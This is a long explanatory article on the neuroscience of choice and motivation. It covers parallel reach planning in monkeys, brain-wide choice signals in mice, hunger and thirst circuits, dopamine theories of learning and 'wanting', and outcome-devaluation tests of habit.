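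The model that Christopoulos and colleagues built for such cases shows that the two kinds of theory are compatible. One part of the model represents how good each prey is, regardless of the movement needed to catch it. These values excite the plans for moving in the corresponding directions, while the expected effort inhibits them. The model continually updates the resulting "relative desirability" of each direction, which determines how much each plan contributes to the movement. The model therefore contains an explicit value for each prey, even though the choice happens among movements.

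### Two reaches at once

The best-known evidence for parallel plans comes from recordings that Cisek and Kalaska published in 2005. A monkey saw two targets in opposite directions and had to remember them after they disappeared. While the monkey waited for a colour cue to show which one to reach for, neurons in the dorsal premotor cortex, an area involved in reaching, were active for both directions. After the cue, activity for the correct reach rose and activity for the other fell.

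Cisek and Kalaska take the activity in premotor cortex as a sign that the monkey prepared both reaches, though it could instead have stored the two locations in a general memory and planned a reach only after the cue. They describe similar results for choices between moving the eyes and moving the arm. When a monkey sees a target but doesn't yet know whether to look at it or reach for it, parietal areas for both kinds of movement become active. Once the monkey knows or decides which movement to make, activity becomes stronger in the area for that movement.

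However, these conclusions depend on averaging. *Single reach plans in dorsal premotor cortex during a two-target task* (Dekleva, Kording and Miller, 2018) points out that the earlier studies of reaching recorded from single neurons and averaged over many trials. Suppose a neuron fires 20 spikes per second when a monkey plans a reach to the right, 4 when it plans one to the left, and 10 when it plans one up or down. If the monkey guesses, planning a reach to the right on half the trials and to the left on the rest, the neuron's average is 12. A neuron with the opposite preference also averages 12. Both averages are above 10 but well below 20, so the monkey appears to have two weak plans at once, even though it had a single strong plan on each trial.

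Cisek and Kalaska had anticipated this problem. They checked how often a neuron's activity exceeded its usual level for targets at right angles to its preferred direction. If the monkey were guessing, activity should be above that level on about half the trials and below it on the rest. But Dekleva and colleagues used simulations to show that this check fails when a monkey nearly always guesses the same way. If it always plans a reach to the right, the right-preferring neuron fires at 20 on every trial, including those where the cue later points left. Left-preferring neurons would reveal the guessing by staying at 4, but the analysis tends to exclude them because it keeps only neurons that respond most to pairs of targets along their preferred direction.

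To avoid averaging across trials, Dekleva and colleagues recorded from between 108 and 154 neurons at once in two monkeys. The monkeys saw one target on some trials, and on others they saw two in opposite directions and had to wait for a cue. The researchers compared the population's activity on each two-target trial with its activity when the monkey was planning a reach to either target alone. They scored the result from 0, for a single plan, to 1, for two equal plans. When they simulated two simultaneous plans, the score was above 0.2 about 85 per cent of the time. In the real recordings, it was that high only 6 per cent of the time in one monkey and 3 per cent in the other, close to the rates on one-target trials.

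The monkeys favoured some targets by about three to one on average, although their favourites changed between sessions. On trials with no cue, where either target was equally likely to bring a reward, the early plan predicted which one a monkey would choose. The early plan also affected choices on cued trials, when the monkeys should have followed the cue. They reached for the wrong target on 16 and 27 per cent of these trials, and in more than 90 per cent of the errors, the monkey either kept to its first plan or switched to the correct plan and then switched back.

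These results seriously weaken the case for parallel plans but don't refute it. The task was easier than the earlier one, since the monkeys had little to remember and plenty of time. Dekleva and colleagues accept that the monkeys may have used a simpler strategy. The main test also used activity from at least 750 milliseconds after the targets appeared, when a brief competition could already have ended. According to Cisek and Kalaska, premotor neurons in the 2005 experiment began to respond to the targets' locations in about 70 milliseconds and to predict the monkey's choice in 110 to 130. Other brain areas may also represent more than one option at once. *Bounded rational decision-making models suggest capacity-limited concurrent motor planning* describes an experiment in which one parietal region represented both a possible reach and a possible eye movement, while a neighbouring region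 represented only the one the monkey went on to make.

### Reaching between two targets

*Grip force when reaching with target uncertainty provides evidence for motor optimization* describes the usual "go-before-you-know" task, in which a person sees two possible targets and must start reaching before the display shows which one is real. The hand typically sets off between the targets, in a direction close to the average of the reaches the person would make to each one alone. Many researchers concluded that the brain had prepared both reaches and blended them.

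On a rival account, people choose a single movement that hedges between the targets. Heading for the middle brings the hand closer to both and leaves time to turn toward either one. In the same way, a goalkeeper can choose to stay central until the striker kicks the ball, without averaging a plan to dive left with a plan to dive right.

The two accounts usually predict the same movement, but they differ when aiming between the targets makes success less likely. Wong and Haith (2017), in *Motor planning flexibly optimizes performance under uncertainty about task goals*, varied how fast people had to move, since moving quickly leaves little time to correct course. At slower speeds, reaches toward the middle succeeded 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 48.3 per cent for reaches aimed directly at one target, and people aimed for the middle on 75.6 per cent of trials. At higher speeds, reaches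 toward the middle succeeded only 34.9 per cent of the time, compared with 44.7 per cent for direct ones, and people aimed for the middle on just 15.7 per cent of trials.

Wong and Haith tested whether people average by default and override the average when they have time to think. They gave a second group much less time to prepare. If averaging were automatic, this group should have aimed for the middle more often than the first group, but it did not.

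Alhussein and Smith (2021), in *Motor planning under uncertainty*, designed an experiment in which the two accounts predict opposite movements. Sixteen people reached while holding a robotic handle that pushed their hands sideways, one way for targets on the left or right and the other way for a target in the centre. With practice, they learned to push back against each force. They then saw the left and right targets together, without knowing which was real, and set off toward the middle. If they were blending the two side reaches, they should have pushed as they had learned to for the side targets, but if they were following a single plan for going up the middle, they should have pushed as they had for the centre target. The forces they produced were much closer to what a single plan predicts.

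In Alhussein and Smith's other experiment, an obstacle blocked the direct path to one target. People reaching toward the middle steered away from the obstacle, whereas averaging predicted that they would copy part of the detour they made around it, even where this took them closer to it. A defender of averaging could explain the earlier result by saying that the learned push depends on where the hand is going rather than on how the brain planned the movement, but that would not explain this one.

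So the hand's path is poor evidence for parallel plans, but other behavioural evidence doesn't depend on it. Oostwoud Wijdenes, Ivry and Bays (2016), in *Competition between movement plans increases motor variability*, report that a movement is less consistent when people prepare another at the same time, which suggests that the plans share a limited resource. In *Computational mechanism underlying switching of motor actions*, people were slower to start a reach when choosing between two targets than when reaching for one, but better at stopping it. We would expect this if each plan weakens the other, as in the example with the two cups, although uncertainty could also weaken a single plan.

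*Action plan co-optimization reveals the parallel encoding of competing reach movements* had people reach for one of two possible targets, one of which they could reach equally well with the wrist turned either way. When reaching for that target, they tended to turn the wrist the way that also suited the other target, and they were faster when they did. The paper presents this as direct evidence that people prepared two plans together, but someone preparing a single movement to suit both targets might do the same.

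On either account, the brain must consider more than one possible goal, because people can't hedge sensibly without using information about where both targets are and how likely each is to be the real one. In Wong and Haith's version, the brain considers several goals in parallel but prepares only one movement. If so, the competition Cisek proposed would happen somewhere before the motor plan, which is closer to the traditional order than he intended.

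### Choice signals across the mouse brain

If choices depend on competition across many circuits, signs of them should appear all over the brain. In 2019, Nicholas Steinmetz and colleagues published recordings from about 30,000 neurons in 42 brain areas, according to *Distributed Coding of Evidence Accumulation across the Mouse Brain*, a later analysis of the data. The ten mice saw striped patches on two screens. They had to turn a wheel to bring the higher-contrast patch to the centre, or keep the wheel still if neither screen showed a patch, as *Neurons embedded in loop‐like motifs act as central hubs for brain‐wide integration* describes. Choice signals appeared in deep structures such as the striatum and the superior colliculus, a midbrain area that helps direct the eyes, at about the same time as in the cortex.

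The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of laboratories in Europe and the United States, has since made a much larger map. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from 621,733 neurons in 279 brain areas of 139 mice, although that count includes clusters of cells that the software could not separate. The main analyses used 62,857 clearly separated neurons in 201 areas. In each trial, a single patch appeared on the left or right, sometimes too faint to see, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre for a drop of water.

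In the tenth of a second before the wheel moved, the firing of 4 per cent of neurons differed according to which way the mouse was about to turn it. The researchers had controlled for the position of the patch and the side where it had recently tended to appear. The largest shares of these neurons were in the hindbrain, cerebellum, midbrain and thalamus, rather than in the frontal cortex, where many researchers have looked for decisions. Once the mouse was moving, activity in 163 of the 201 areas carried information about the wheel's speed. *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making* similarly found that neurons throughout the brain carried signals about licking in mice that licked to report a visual change.

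These findings make it unlikely that a single area contains all the activity related to a choice. They don't show that all these areas cause the choice, because a choice signal could begin in one area and spread to the others. A tenth of a second is plenty of time for a signal to spread, since signals from the eye reached the mouse's primary visual cortex only about 8 milliseconds after they reached the visual part of the thalamus.

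The timing of choice signals is of only limited help in working out where choices are made. Some of the earliest signals appeared almost simultaneously in the thalamus and cortex, while some of the strongest appeared later, in the brainstem. When Meshulam and colleagues tested statistically whether activity in one area helped to predict activity in another, influence mostly seemed to run both ways. They could not determine which areas help to form a decision and which only prepare the movement or receive a copy of the command. They also note that silencing areas with choice signals sometimes has little effect on behaviour, as with the rats that chose between familiar pellets without their OFC.

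The maps also show less about wanting than about choosing a direction. Every mouse in the 2025 map was working for water and turned the wheel left or right only to get it. Mapping desire would require animals that want different things at different times, like the mice choosing between food and water in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*.

But the map does provide evidence about how widely a bias can spread. The patch appeared on one side 80 per cent of the time for a while, then mostly on the other, so a mouse could make a good guess even when it could not see the patch. *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* reports that the mouse's expectation, which depended on its own recent actions, influenced activity at every level from early visual areas to motor areas. An expectation that looks like a single thing from the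 outside may therefore act on many parts of the brain at once.

### Do decisions cause actions?

In a 2026 article in the *Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience*, Thomas James, a psychologist at Indiana University, draws a more radical conclusion, that decisions don't cause actions at all. Neuroscience News' *Why the Brain Doesn’t Need Choices to Generate Intent* explains that he rejects the "sandwich model", in which deciding is a separate stage between perceiving and acting. He says the brain has mechanisms for sensing and for moving, but none that correspond to deciding. In his account, sensory and motor processes interact continuously with the body and the environment, and we then describe the resulting behaviour as a decision.

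James compares a decision to an object's centre of mass. It is useful for describing how a chair will fall, but nobody can move it without moving the chair, and it doesn't push on anything. He argues that decisions are likewise abstract, and that only physical things can cause physical events. He also compares talk of decisions to the statement that a university "took certain actions" during a protest, which may be a fair summary but leaves out the meetings between officials and the phone call to the police.

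James's main example is a simple robot that follows walls. It has modules for sensing and moving, but none for setting goals or making plans. An observer who watched it travel neatly around a room might think it intended to follow the wall. James argues that if a robot can look purposeful without a decision-making system, people might too. He adds that a central controller would explain little, because it would amount to a small person inside the head, whose decisions would have to be explained by a still smaller person.

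The argument from physics is the weakest part of James's case. A centre of mass has no effects of its own, but that doesn't show decisions are like centres of mass. If a decision is a pattern of neural activity, it is physical and can cause things, just as a traffic jam can make someone late although it consists only of cars. The university example also works against James. The detailed account of the protest includes a phone call with particular content, and without that call the police would not have come. Neuroscientists need to find out whether a detailed account of the brain includes anything similar.

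The objection that a controller amounts to a small person in the head applies only if the controller can do everything the whole person can. The control unit in the Stroop model only adds the same input to one pathway, so it makes no decision that needs explaining. *Banishing the Control Homunculi in Studies of Action Control and Behavior Change* describes experiments in which magnetic pulses to parts of the prefrontal and premotor cortex changed how people selected or reprogrammed actions. Such areas can influence a choice without being a separate decision-maker.

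The robot, like Dennett's chess program, shows that behaviour can look purposeful without a represented goal. But the robot always does the same kind of thing. If following the wall took it away from its charger, it would presumably still follow the wall. The coffee drinker, by contrast, will take the tea if she has already had three coffees, even though the cups are in their usual places and allow the same two reaches. Something inside her must have changed for her to make the other reach.

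This is a difficulty for any account that relies only on links between sensing and moving. *How action selection can be embodied* notes that very few scientists would now explicitly defend the sandwich model, but also that the surroundings alone are highly unlikely to determine what people do. In the affordance competition hypothesis, the biases also help determine the action. They have to depend on what the person wants, or the competition would have the same result whether she wanted coffee or tea.

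James could accept this and still deny that the biases add up to a goal. In the example with the two cups, the 4 from the prefrontal cortex might depend on a state that means "coffee", which would also send her to the café if the kitchen ran out. Or the extra 6 might come from half a dozen sources, such as the smell, the hour and the memory of last week's bad tea, each of which favours only that reach. The coffee group would end at 16 either way, so recordings from premotor cortex can't distinguish these possibilities. Researchers would have to trace the biases to their sources and change them there.

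### From reaching to choosing a career

Cisek and Kalaska limit their claim to continuous, real-time behaviour. They accept that someone answering an email probably reads it, thinks and then types a reply, largely in that order. They trace the traditional picture to research on problems such as chess, in which a player thinks for a long time before moving a piece.

Choosing a career is more like answering the email. Suppose the coffee drinker has job offers from a hospital and a school. Neither job is in front of her the way a cup is. She would accept either by signing her name in the same way, so a competition between hand movements could not decide which job she takes. She could also make the same choice with quite different movements, by accepting the hospital's offer over the phone. Böhm and Lee's rats showed something similar on a small scale when they remembered which goal to return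 to before they could know which way they would have to run.

A supporter of affordance competition might answer that the same mechanism also works on more abstract options. The basal ganglia connect with prefrontal areas in much the same way as with premotor areas, and Cisek and Kalaska take this as a sign that the basal ganglia help to select among abstract options too. They also describe an experiment in which people moved a cursor to answer questions such as whether the sky is ever green. The cursor's path varied with how confident people were, so even an answer about a fact was not fully separate from the movement that expressed it. *Prefrontal modulation of striatal engagement* proposes separate loops between the cortex and striatum for goals, strategies and actions. In a rat digging for food, one loop would keep it working for the food, another would keep it following a particular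 smell, and a third would make it go left.

But if the hypothesis is extended in this way, the competitors are something like "work at the hospital" and "work at the school" rather than movements. Mutual inhibition could still select one without a central decider, but the winning state would have to last for months and guide her in many different situations, like the single pattern that might represent her promotion.

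Some careers probably develop without any such state. A student takes a summer job at a hospital because it is near her home, stays because she likes the people, and applies for training because her supervisor hands her the form. Each step could have been settled by a competition among the options available that week. Ten years later, her friends may say that she always wanted to be a nurse, but this may be true only as a description of her behavior, as it was when the chess program was said to want to get its queen out early.

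## How do hunger, thirst and dopamine steer behaviour?

Being thirsty, tired or full can change whether someone chooses coffee or tea, so these states must influence whichever circuits make the choice. For basic bodily needs, researchers know a good deal about where that influence starts. Activating one small group of neurons in or near the hypothalamus can make a sated animal eat or drink. A signal from one small place can therefore produce a desire, even if the desire's effects are spread through much of the brain.

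### Making a full mouse eat

The best-studied hunger neurons, called AgRP neurons after a molecule they release, are a small group near the base of the hypothalamus. They become more active the longer an animal goes without food, partly because of hormones in the blood. *Understanding how discrete populations of hypothalamic neurons orchestrate complicated behavioral states* explains that one of these hormones, leptin, comes from fat cells and quietens the neurons. Activating AgRP neurons makes animals search for food and eat intensely, while silencing them can make animals starve. In *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking*, mice that had drunk their fill of liquid food started licking again when light activated these neurons.

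*Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* describes the puzzle of how AgRP neurons could drive eating if they are silent while the mouse eats. When a hungry mouse sees or smells food, these neurons fall quiet within seconds, often before the first bite, and stay quiet for the rest of the meal.

In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, experimenters used light to activate the AgRP neurons of well-fed mice for an hour with no food in the cage. They switched off the light before giving the mice food. The mice ate almost as much as they would have after a night without food. Every mouse did this on its first trial, so the effect did not depend on learning. The neurons must cause some change that outlasts their firing, and later work attributes it to neuropeptide Y, a signalling molecule they release. Low AgRP activity during a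 meal therefore does not show that a mouse is no longer hungry.

### Thirst across the brain

The brain detects thirst in much the same way. Neurons in two small structures near the hypothalamus respond when the blood becomes too concentrated or contains more of a hormone that signals a fluid shortage. They pass this information to a third structure, which relays it to the rest of the brain through at least three parallel pathways, according to *The forebrain thirst circuit drives drinking through negative reinforcement*. Stimulating the neurons makes animals drink, and animals will also work to stop the stimulation. This fits the old theory of drive reduction, in which drinking is rewarding because it ends an unpleasant state.

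Allen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Thirst regulates motivated behavior through modulation of brainwide neural population dynamics*, recorded from 23,881 neurons in 34 brain regions of 21 mice. Thirsty mice could get water by licking a spout after one smell but not after another. They stopped responding after about 226 trials on average, once they had drunk enough. The researchers then presented the same smells about 78 more times.

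In thirsty mice, the smell that signalled water set off activity that began in the olfactory areas after about 150 milliseconds and reached every recorded region by about 300. The mice started licking at about 860 milliseconds. During the task, 54 per cent of the neurons changed their firing. In sated mice, the same smell produced only a brief response. A decoder could still easily distinguish it from the other smell in the task using activity in the olfactory areas, but could barely do so using activity in much of the rest of the brain.

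Thirst also affected the brain before any smell arrived. In 35 per cent of the neurons, spread across every region, the resting firing rate differed between thirsty and sated periods. About 55 per cent of these neurons fired faster when the mouse was thirsty and the rest fired faster when it was sated, so thirst does not simply make the brain more active. Allen and colleagues compare thirst to a set of starting conditions, because what follows the same smell depends on the state the brain is already in.

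Mice become sated during a session, so tiredness or the passage of time could have caused some of these changes. To test this, the researchers waited until seven of the mice were sated, then used light to activate the thirst neurons in one of the small sensing structures. The mice began licking again, on 94 per cent of the trials that offered water, compared with 97 per cent when they had been naturally thirsty. Activity across the brain moved back towards its thirsty pattern, to about the level it had reached shortly before the mice became sated. When the light went off, their behaviour and brain activity returned to the sated state.

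The stimulation only partly returned brain activity to its thirsty pattern. Of the neurons that had slowed down as the mice became sated, 67 per cent sped up during the stimulation, compared with about half expected by chance. In a few regions, including the medial prefrontal cortex, activity still looked like that of a sated mouse even though the mice were drinking eagerly, perhaps because it reflected how much they had recently drunk. This finding is uncertain, because it rests on only one to three recordings from each of these regions during stimulation.

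Some evidence suggests a similar arrangement in people. *Human thirst behavior requires transformation of sensory inputs by intrinsic brain networks* reports brain scans in which the relay structure seemed to detect the need for water and then influence the intention to drink through several large networks. But the study inferred this order from a statistical analysis of correlations, without switching any brain region on or off to test it.

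### Is water the goal?

The activity of the thirst neurons varies with the body's need for water, experimenters can change it while the body stays the same, and many other processes respond to it. This is better evidence of separability and use than we have for any value signal in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC). But the neurons seem to represent a shortage of fluid, and a shortage signal can lead an animal to seek water without representing water or how to get it.

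The experiment with sated mice can't show whether the pattern of activity is specific to thirst or is a form of arousal that other needs share. The mice had their heads fixed in front of a spout that gave only water, so a general increase in alertness might also have made them lick. Allen and colleagues leave this question open. Hunger and thirst clearly differ somewhere in the brain, since hunger neurons make animals eat and thirst neurons make them drink. A more informative test would activate one group or the other in mice free to choose between food and water, and look for the point at which activity across the brain begins to differ.

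A drive could have a specific target without representing it. The psychologist Frederick Toates suggested in the 1980s that an internal state and an external cue combine to produce motivation, as *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* recounts. The sight of food attracts a hungry animal much more than a full one. On this account, the hunger signal doesn't have to represent bread, because the bread itself, or a cue the animal has learned to associate with it, specifies the target. Most research on how cues come to motivate animals has concerned dopamine.

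### Dopamine and learning

Researchers credit dopamine with two main roles. It supports learning by signalling that an outcome was better or worse than expected, and motivation by making rewards and their cues attractive at the moment an animal meets them.

The learning theory uses a quantity called the reward prediction error, which in the actor-critic was simply δ = r − V. A fuller version, known as temporal difference learning, also takes into account what the animal can now expect:

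δ = r + γ · V(new) − V(old)

Here r is the reward that has just arrived, V(old) is the value of the situation a moment ago, V(new) is the value of the situation now, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a monkey hears a tone and then gets juice worth 1. The tone comes without warning, so the value of the situation just before it stays at 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, let γ be 1, and let the monkey change the value of the tone by half of each error at the juice. The first three trials go like this:

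| Trial | Value of the tone beforehand | Error at the tone | Error at the juice | Value of the tone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

The error moves from the juice to the tone. If the juice does not arrive on the fourth trial, the error when it was due is −0.875.

In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that many dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like this. The neurons fired more for an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted one, did not change their firing for a fully expected reward, and fired less when an expected reward failed to come. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) puts the share of neurons that behave this way at 55 to 80 per cent of those recorded.

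Later experiments tested whether the signal causes learning. Normally, a rat that already knows a tone predicts food learns little about a light added to the tone, because the food is no surprise. In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues activated rats' dopamine neurons in this situation, and the rats did learn about the added cue.

A prediction error is nevertheless a poor candidate for a desire. By the third year, the coffee drinker expects her usual cup, so its arrival should produce almost no error, yet she wants it as much as ever. In this theory, V, the stored value that the errors have built up, is the closest thing to her desire.

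### "Wanting" without "liking"

For a long time, most researchers thought that dopamine produces pleasure. The psychologist Kent Berridge initially believed this too, and tested it by watching rats' faces. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. If dopamine caused pleasure, a rat without it should stop licking its lips at sweet tastes.

*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in their striatum. These rats never ate or drank voluntarily, and pursued no other reward. But when experimenters put a sweet solution into their mouths, they licked their lips as much as normal rats. They could also learn to dislike the taste after it was paired with illness. In other experiments, stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more without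 making them seem to enjoy it more.

In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) concluded that dopamine is responsible for neither pleasure nor learning about it. They proposed that it gives rewards and their cues incentive salience, a pull that makes an animal notice, approach and work for them. They call this "wanting", in quotation marks, to distinguish it from a person's considered desire for an outcome, which may involve no such pull. Likewise, "liking" is the immediate reaction to a pleasant taste, which can show in an animal's facial expressions even if the animal feels no conscious pleasure.

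Rats with almost no dopamine have trouble starting any movement, so their failure to eat may not show a lack of "wanting" in particular. Evidence from people helps a little. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they are apathetic about getting them. Drugs that suppress dopamine also reduce how much people say they want a reward, but not how much they like it. These results make it hard to argue that dopamine is needed for pleasure. They are less decisive about dopamine's role in learning, because losing the ability to learn from surprises would not necessarily change how something tastes.

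### A disgusting cue becomes attractive

In the clearest test of the idea that desire is a stored value, Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013, *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*) trained 12 rats with metal levers that came out of the wall. After one lever appeared, a tube delivered a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

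The experimenters then gave the rats two injections that made their bodies behave as if they were dangerously short of sodium. Laboratory rats get plenty of salt in their food, so they had never been in this state before. The next day, the levers appeared but no solution followed. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it within a few seconds. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever hardly changed, and they still ignored the third lever. Several days later, when their sodium had recovered, the rats were much less attracted to the salt lever.

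A stored value could not have produced this, because the rats had not yet tasted the salt in their new state. Suppose training had given the salt lever a value of −1, and strong salt was now worth +1 to the rat. If each taste closed a tenth of the remaining gap, the lever's value would be −0.8 after one taste and −0.62 after two, and it would not rise above zero until the seventh. A stored tendency to avoid the lever could not explain the behaviour either, because nothing had happened to change it.

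The rats must instead have remembered what the lever predicted, a strong taste of salt, and their brains must have worked out what that taste was worth in their present condition. Mike Robinson and Berridge describe this with a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, in which the current bodily state, κ, adjusts the learned value at the moment the animal meets the cue:

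"wanting" = (r + log κ) + γ · V(new)

In the state in which the rat learned about the lever, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the learned value is unchanged. If r is −1 and nothing further is expected, raising κ to 20 adds about 3, so the lever's pull becomes about +2. The addition matters because multiplying a negative value by a positive κ could never make it positive.

The formula doesn't explain why the salt lever changed and the others did not. For that, κ has to depend on what each cue predicts, so the brain must have kept a record of the taste as well as of how bad it was. Part of what the rats "wanted" therefore seems to have been explicitly represented, although its worth was not stored anywhere. This was a goal only in a modest sense, because the rats were not carrying out a plan to get salt. Nibbling the lever had never produced it, and it arrived whatever they did. In other experiments,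 rats short of sodium did not work for salt until they had tasted it in that state, so the sudden change seems to depend on having a cue in front of them.

Dopamine's role here is less clear than the theory suggests. In separate rats, the combination of the lever and the salt shortage strongly activated neurons in the nucleus accumbens, a target of dopamine in the striatum, and in the midbrain area that contains dopamine neurons. But this activity does not show that the change depended on dopamine. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that silencing the nucleus accumbens reduced animals' motivation for salt, whereas blocking its dopamine receptors had no effect on their salt appetite. Because the tests differed, dopamine may still affect how strongly a cue attracts an animal, but the body seems able to create a desire for salt without it.

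### Wanting what one judges bad

If a bodily state can make a disgusting cue attractive, a drug that acts on the same system might make its cues more attractive than the person's past enjoyment of the drug would justify. This is the central idea of the incentive-sensitization theory, which Terry Robinson and Berridge proposed in 1993. Repeated drug use makes some people's dopamine systems respond more strongly to the drug and its cues, and the change can last for years after they stop. Their "wanting" therefore grows while their "liking" stays the same or declines. A person who sincerely judges that the drug is ruining her life, and no longer expects to enjoy it much, may still feel a powerful urge to take it.

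The main rival explanation is that people keep taking drugs to escape withdrawal. Terry Robinson and Berridge accept that many do, but point out that people often relapse months after withdrawal has ended. They also note that flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving on a long flight until near the end, although withdrawal alone should make it grow steadily from take-off. Their theory attributes this to the setting, since an aircraft cabin signals that no cigarette is available.

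In one experiment, cocaine users could press either of two buttons, one for a very low dose of cocaine and the other for salt water. They said that both buttons were worthless and that they were sampling them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Terry Robinson and Berridge interpret this as "wanting" without any conscious desire for what they chose. A drug effect too weak to notice may instead have strengthened the users' tendency to press that button. On either reading, what the users said about their preferences was a poor guide to what controlled their choices.

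Only some drug users become addicted (perhaps 25 to 40 per cent of those who try heroin), and the theory is meant to explain only those cases. Some critics doubt that it explains all of them, arguing that opioid use doesn't depend on the dopamine system in the way that cocaine use does. Robinson and Berridge (2026) respond to this argument in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* Other researchers think that addiction involves too little dopamine activity rather than too much. Robinson and Berridge reply that low dopamine activity at rest is compatible with an excessive response to cues, and that scans taken in an unfamiliar laboratory may miss that response, much as the cabin suppresses the smoker's craving.

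### What does dopamine encode?

The prediction error theory is still the standard, but Dudhabhate and Costa think the field is about to improve it greatly or abandon it. One reason is that dopamine neurons vary more than the original theory assumed. Some respond to movement, and *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025) describes a signal in mice that strengthens repeated actions whatever their value, which may help train habits. Another reason is that dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens can rise steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. This looks more like motivation than surprise, but an error signal could also rise steadily if the brain's estimate of value increases faster and faster near the goal.

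A more serious challenge is that dopamine also responds to surprises unrelated to reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (2025), animals experienced pairs of neutral cues before either cue had been linked to reward. Dopamine in the striatum signalled errors in predicting these cues, at the same sites where it later signalled errors in predicting reward. If dopamine responds to prediction errors of any kind, a burst of it does not by itself show that the animal has met something valuable.

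Other researchers question how the theory counts experience. In the three-trial example, the theory predicts the same learning whether the trials are a minute or an hour apart. But *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) found that mice learn more from each reward the longer they have waited since the last one. By this rule, six trials ten minutes apart teach a mouse as much as 60 trials a minute apart. The paper explains this by retrospective learning, in which a reward prompts the brain to work out what came before it. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) adds that the usual method of unlearning, presenting the cue without the reward, suppressed the behaviour but left the memory in place. Animals lost the memory only when the reward came without the cue.

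Recent work also supports a more refined form of the older theory. In *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* (2025), mice chose between two options that changed without warning. Dopamine release fitted prediction errors well, provided the researchers calculated those errors from what the mouse could infer about the current state of the task, rather than just from its recent rewards.

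*The phantastic organ* (2026) argues that dopamine encodes the brain's confidence in its current plan rather than value. An unexpected reward usually raises that confidence, so this theory and the value-based one often make the same predictions. They differ when an animal learns something that helps it choose but brings no reward, which should release dopamine if dopamine encodes confidence. If this proposal is right, a burst of dopamine when the coffee drinker smells coffee would reflect how sure her brain is about heading for the kitchen, not how good the coffee will be.

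## How does outcome devaluation separate wanting from habit?

The rats that suddenly craved salt nibbled a lever that had never produced any, so their behavior could not show whether a rat ever does one thing in order to get another. A hungry rat that presses a lever for food seems to do that. It may press because it wants the food and expects pressing to bring it. But after enough practice, the sight of the lever alone might trigger pressing, and the two cases look the same while the food is still worth having. Outcome devaluation distinguishes them by making the food worthless.

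### The procedure

A rat first learns to press a lever for a particular food, such as sucrose pellets. The experimenters then make that food unwanted, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by injecting it with lithium chloride after it eats some, which makes it feel sick and puts it off the food. Finally, they count how often the rat presses the lever when pressing no longer produces anything.

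Experimenters have to train the rat while the food is still good, or it would never press the lever. They then have to devalue the food when the rat isn't pressing, because a rat that pressed, ate and fell ill might simply learn to avoid the lever.

Withholding food is the most important part of the test. If the lever still delivered pellets, their disgusting taste would discourage pressing even in a rat that didn't know what the lever produced. Without pellets, the rat must rely on memory. It learned separately that pressing produces these pellets and that they are disgusting. If it presses less from the start, it has probably combined these two facts.

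All rats slow down once the food stops, so experimenters must compare the devalued rats with rats that still like the food. After this test, they often bring the food back to check that the devaluation worked. In *Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation*, for example, rats had an hour of unlimited pellets, then five minutes with a lever that did nothing, then 25 minutes in which the lever produced pellets again.

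Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, gave hungry rats two foods, one earned by pressing a lever and one given freely. They then made half the rats averse to the earned food and the other half averse to the free food. In a later test without food, the rats averse to the earned food pressed less than the others. When food was returned, the two aversions proved equally strong.

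These rats had earned only 100 rewards, according to Nelson's *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (2006). Christopher Adams had found no such effect in 1980, after five days of training in which the lever mostly delivered pellets about once a minute. His rats kept pressing the lever after they had learned to dislike the pellets, and pressed less only when pellets were delivered again.

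### Does practice turn an action into a habit?

In 1982, Adams tested whether the amount of training explained the difference. Rats that had earned 100 rewards, one for each press, pressed less after devaluation. Rats that had earned 500 pressed as much as rats that still liked the food, even though they had come to dislike it, as shown by the drop in their pressing once it produced food again.

The second group had pressed more, eaten more and trained for longer, so Adams varied these separately. In his further experiments, the rats earned their first 50 rewards with one press each, after which only one press in nine or ten paid off on average. Nelson gives the designs, from which one can work out the approximate number of presses:

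| Training | Presses | Rewards received | Less pressing after devaluation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for every press | 100 | 100 | Yes |
| Reward for every press | 500 | 500 | No |
| Reward for one press in nine, over 2 days | 500 | 100 | Yes |
| Reward for one press in nine, over 10 days | 500 | 100 | No |
| Reward for one press in ten | 550 | 100 | Yes |
| Reward for one press in ten | 4,550 | 500 | No |
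| Reward for one press in ten, plus free rewards | 550 | About 500 | No |

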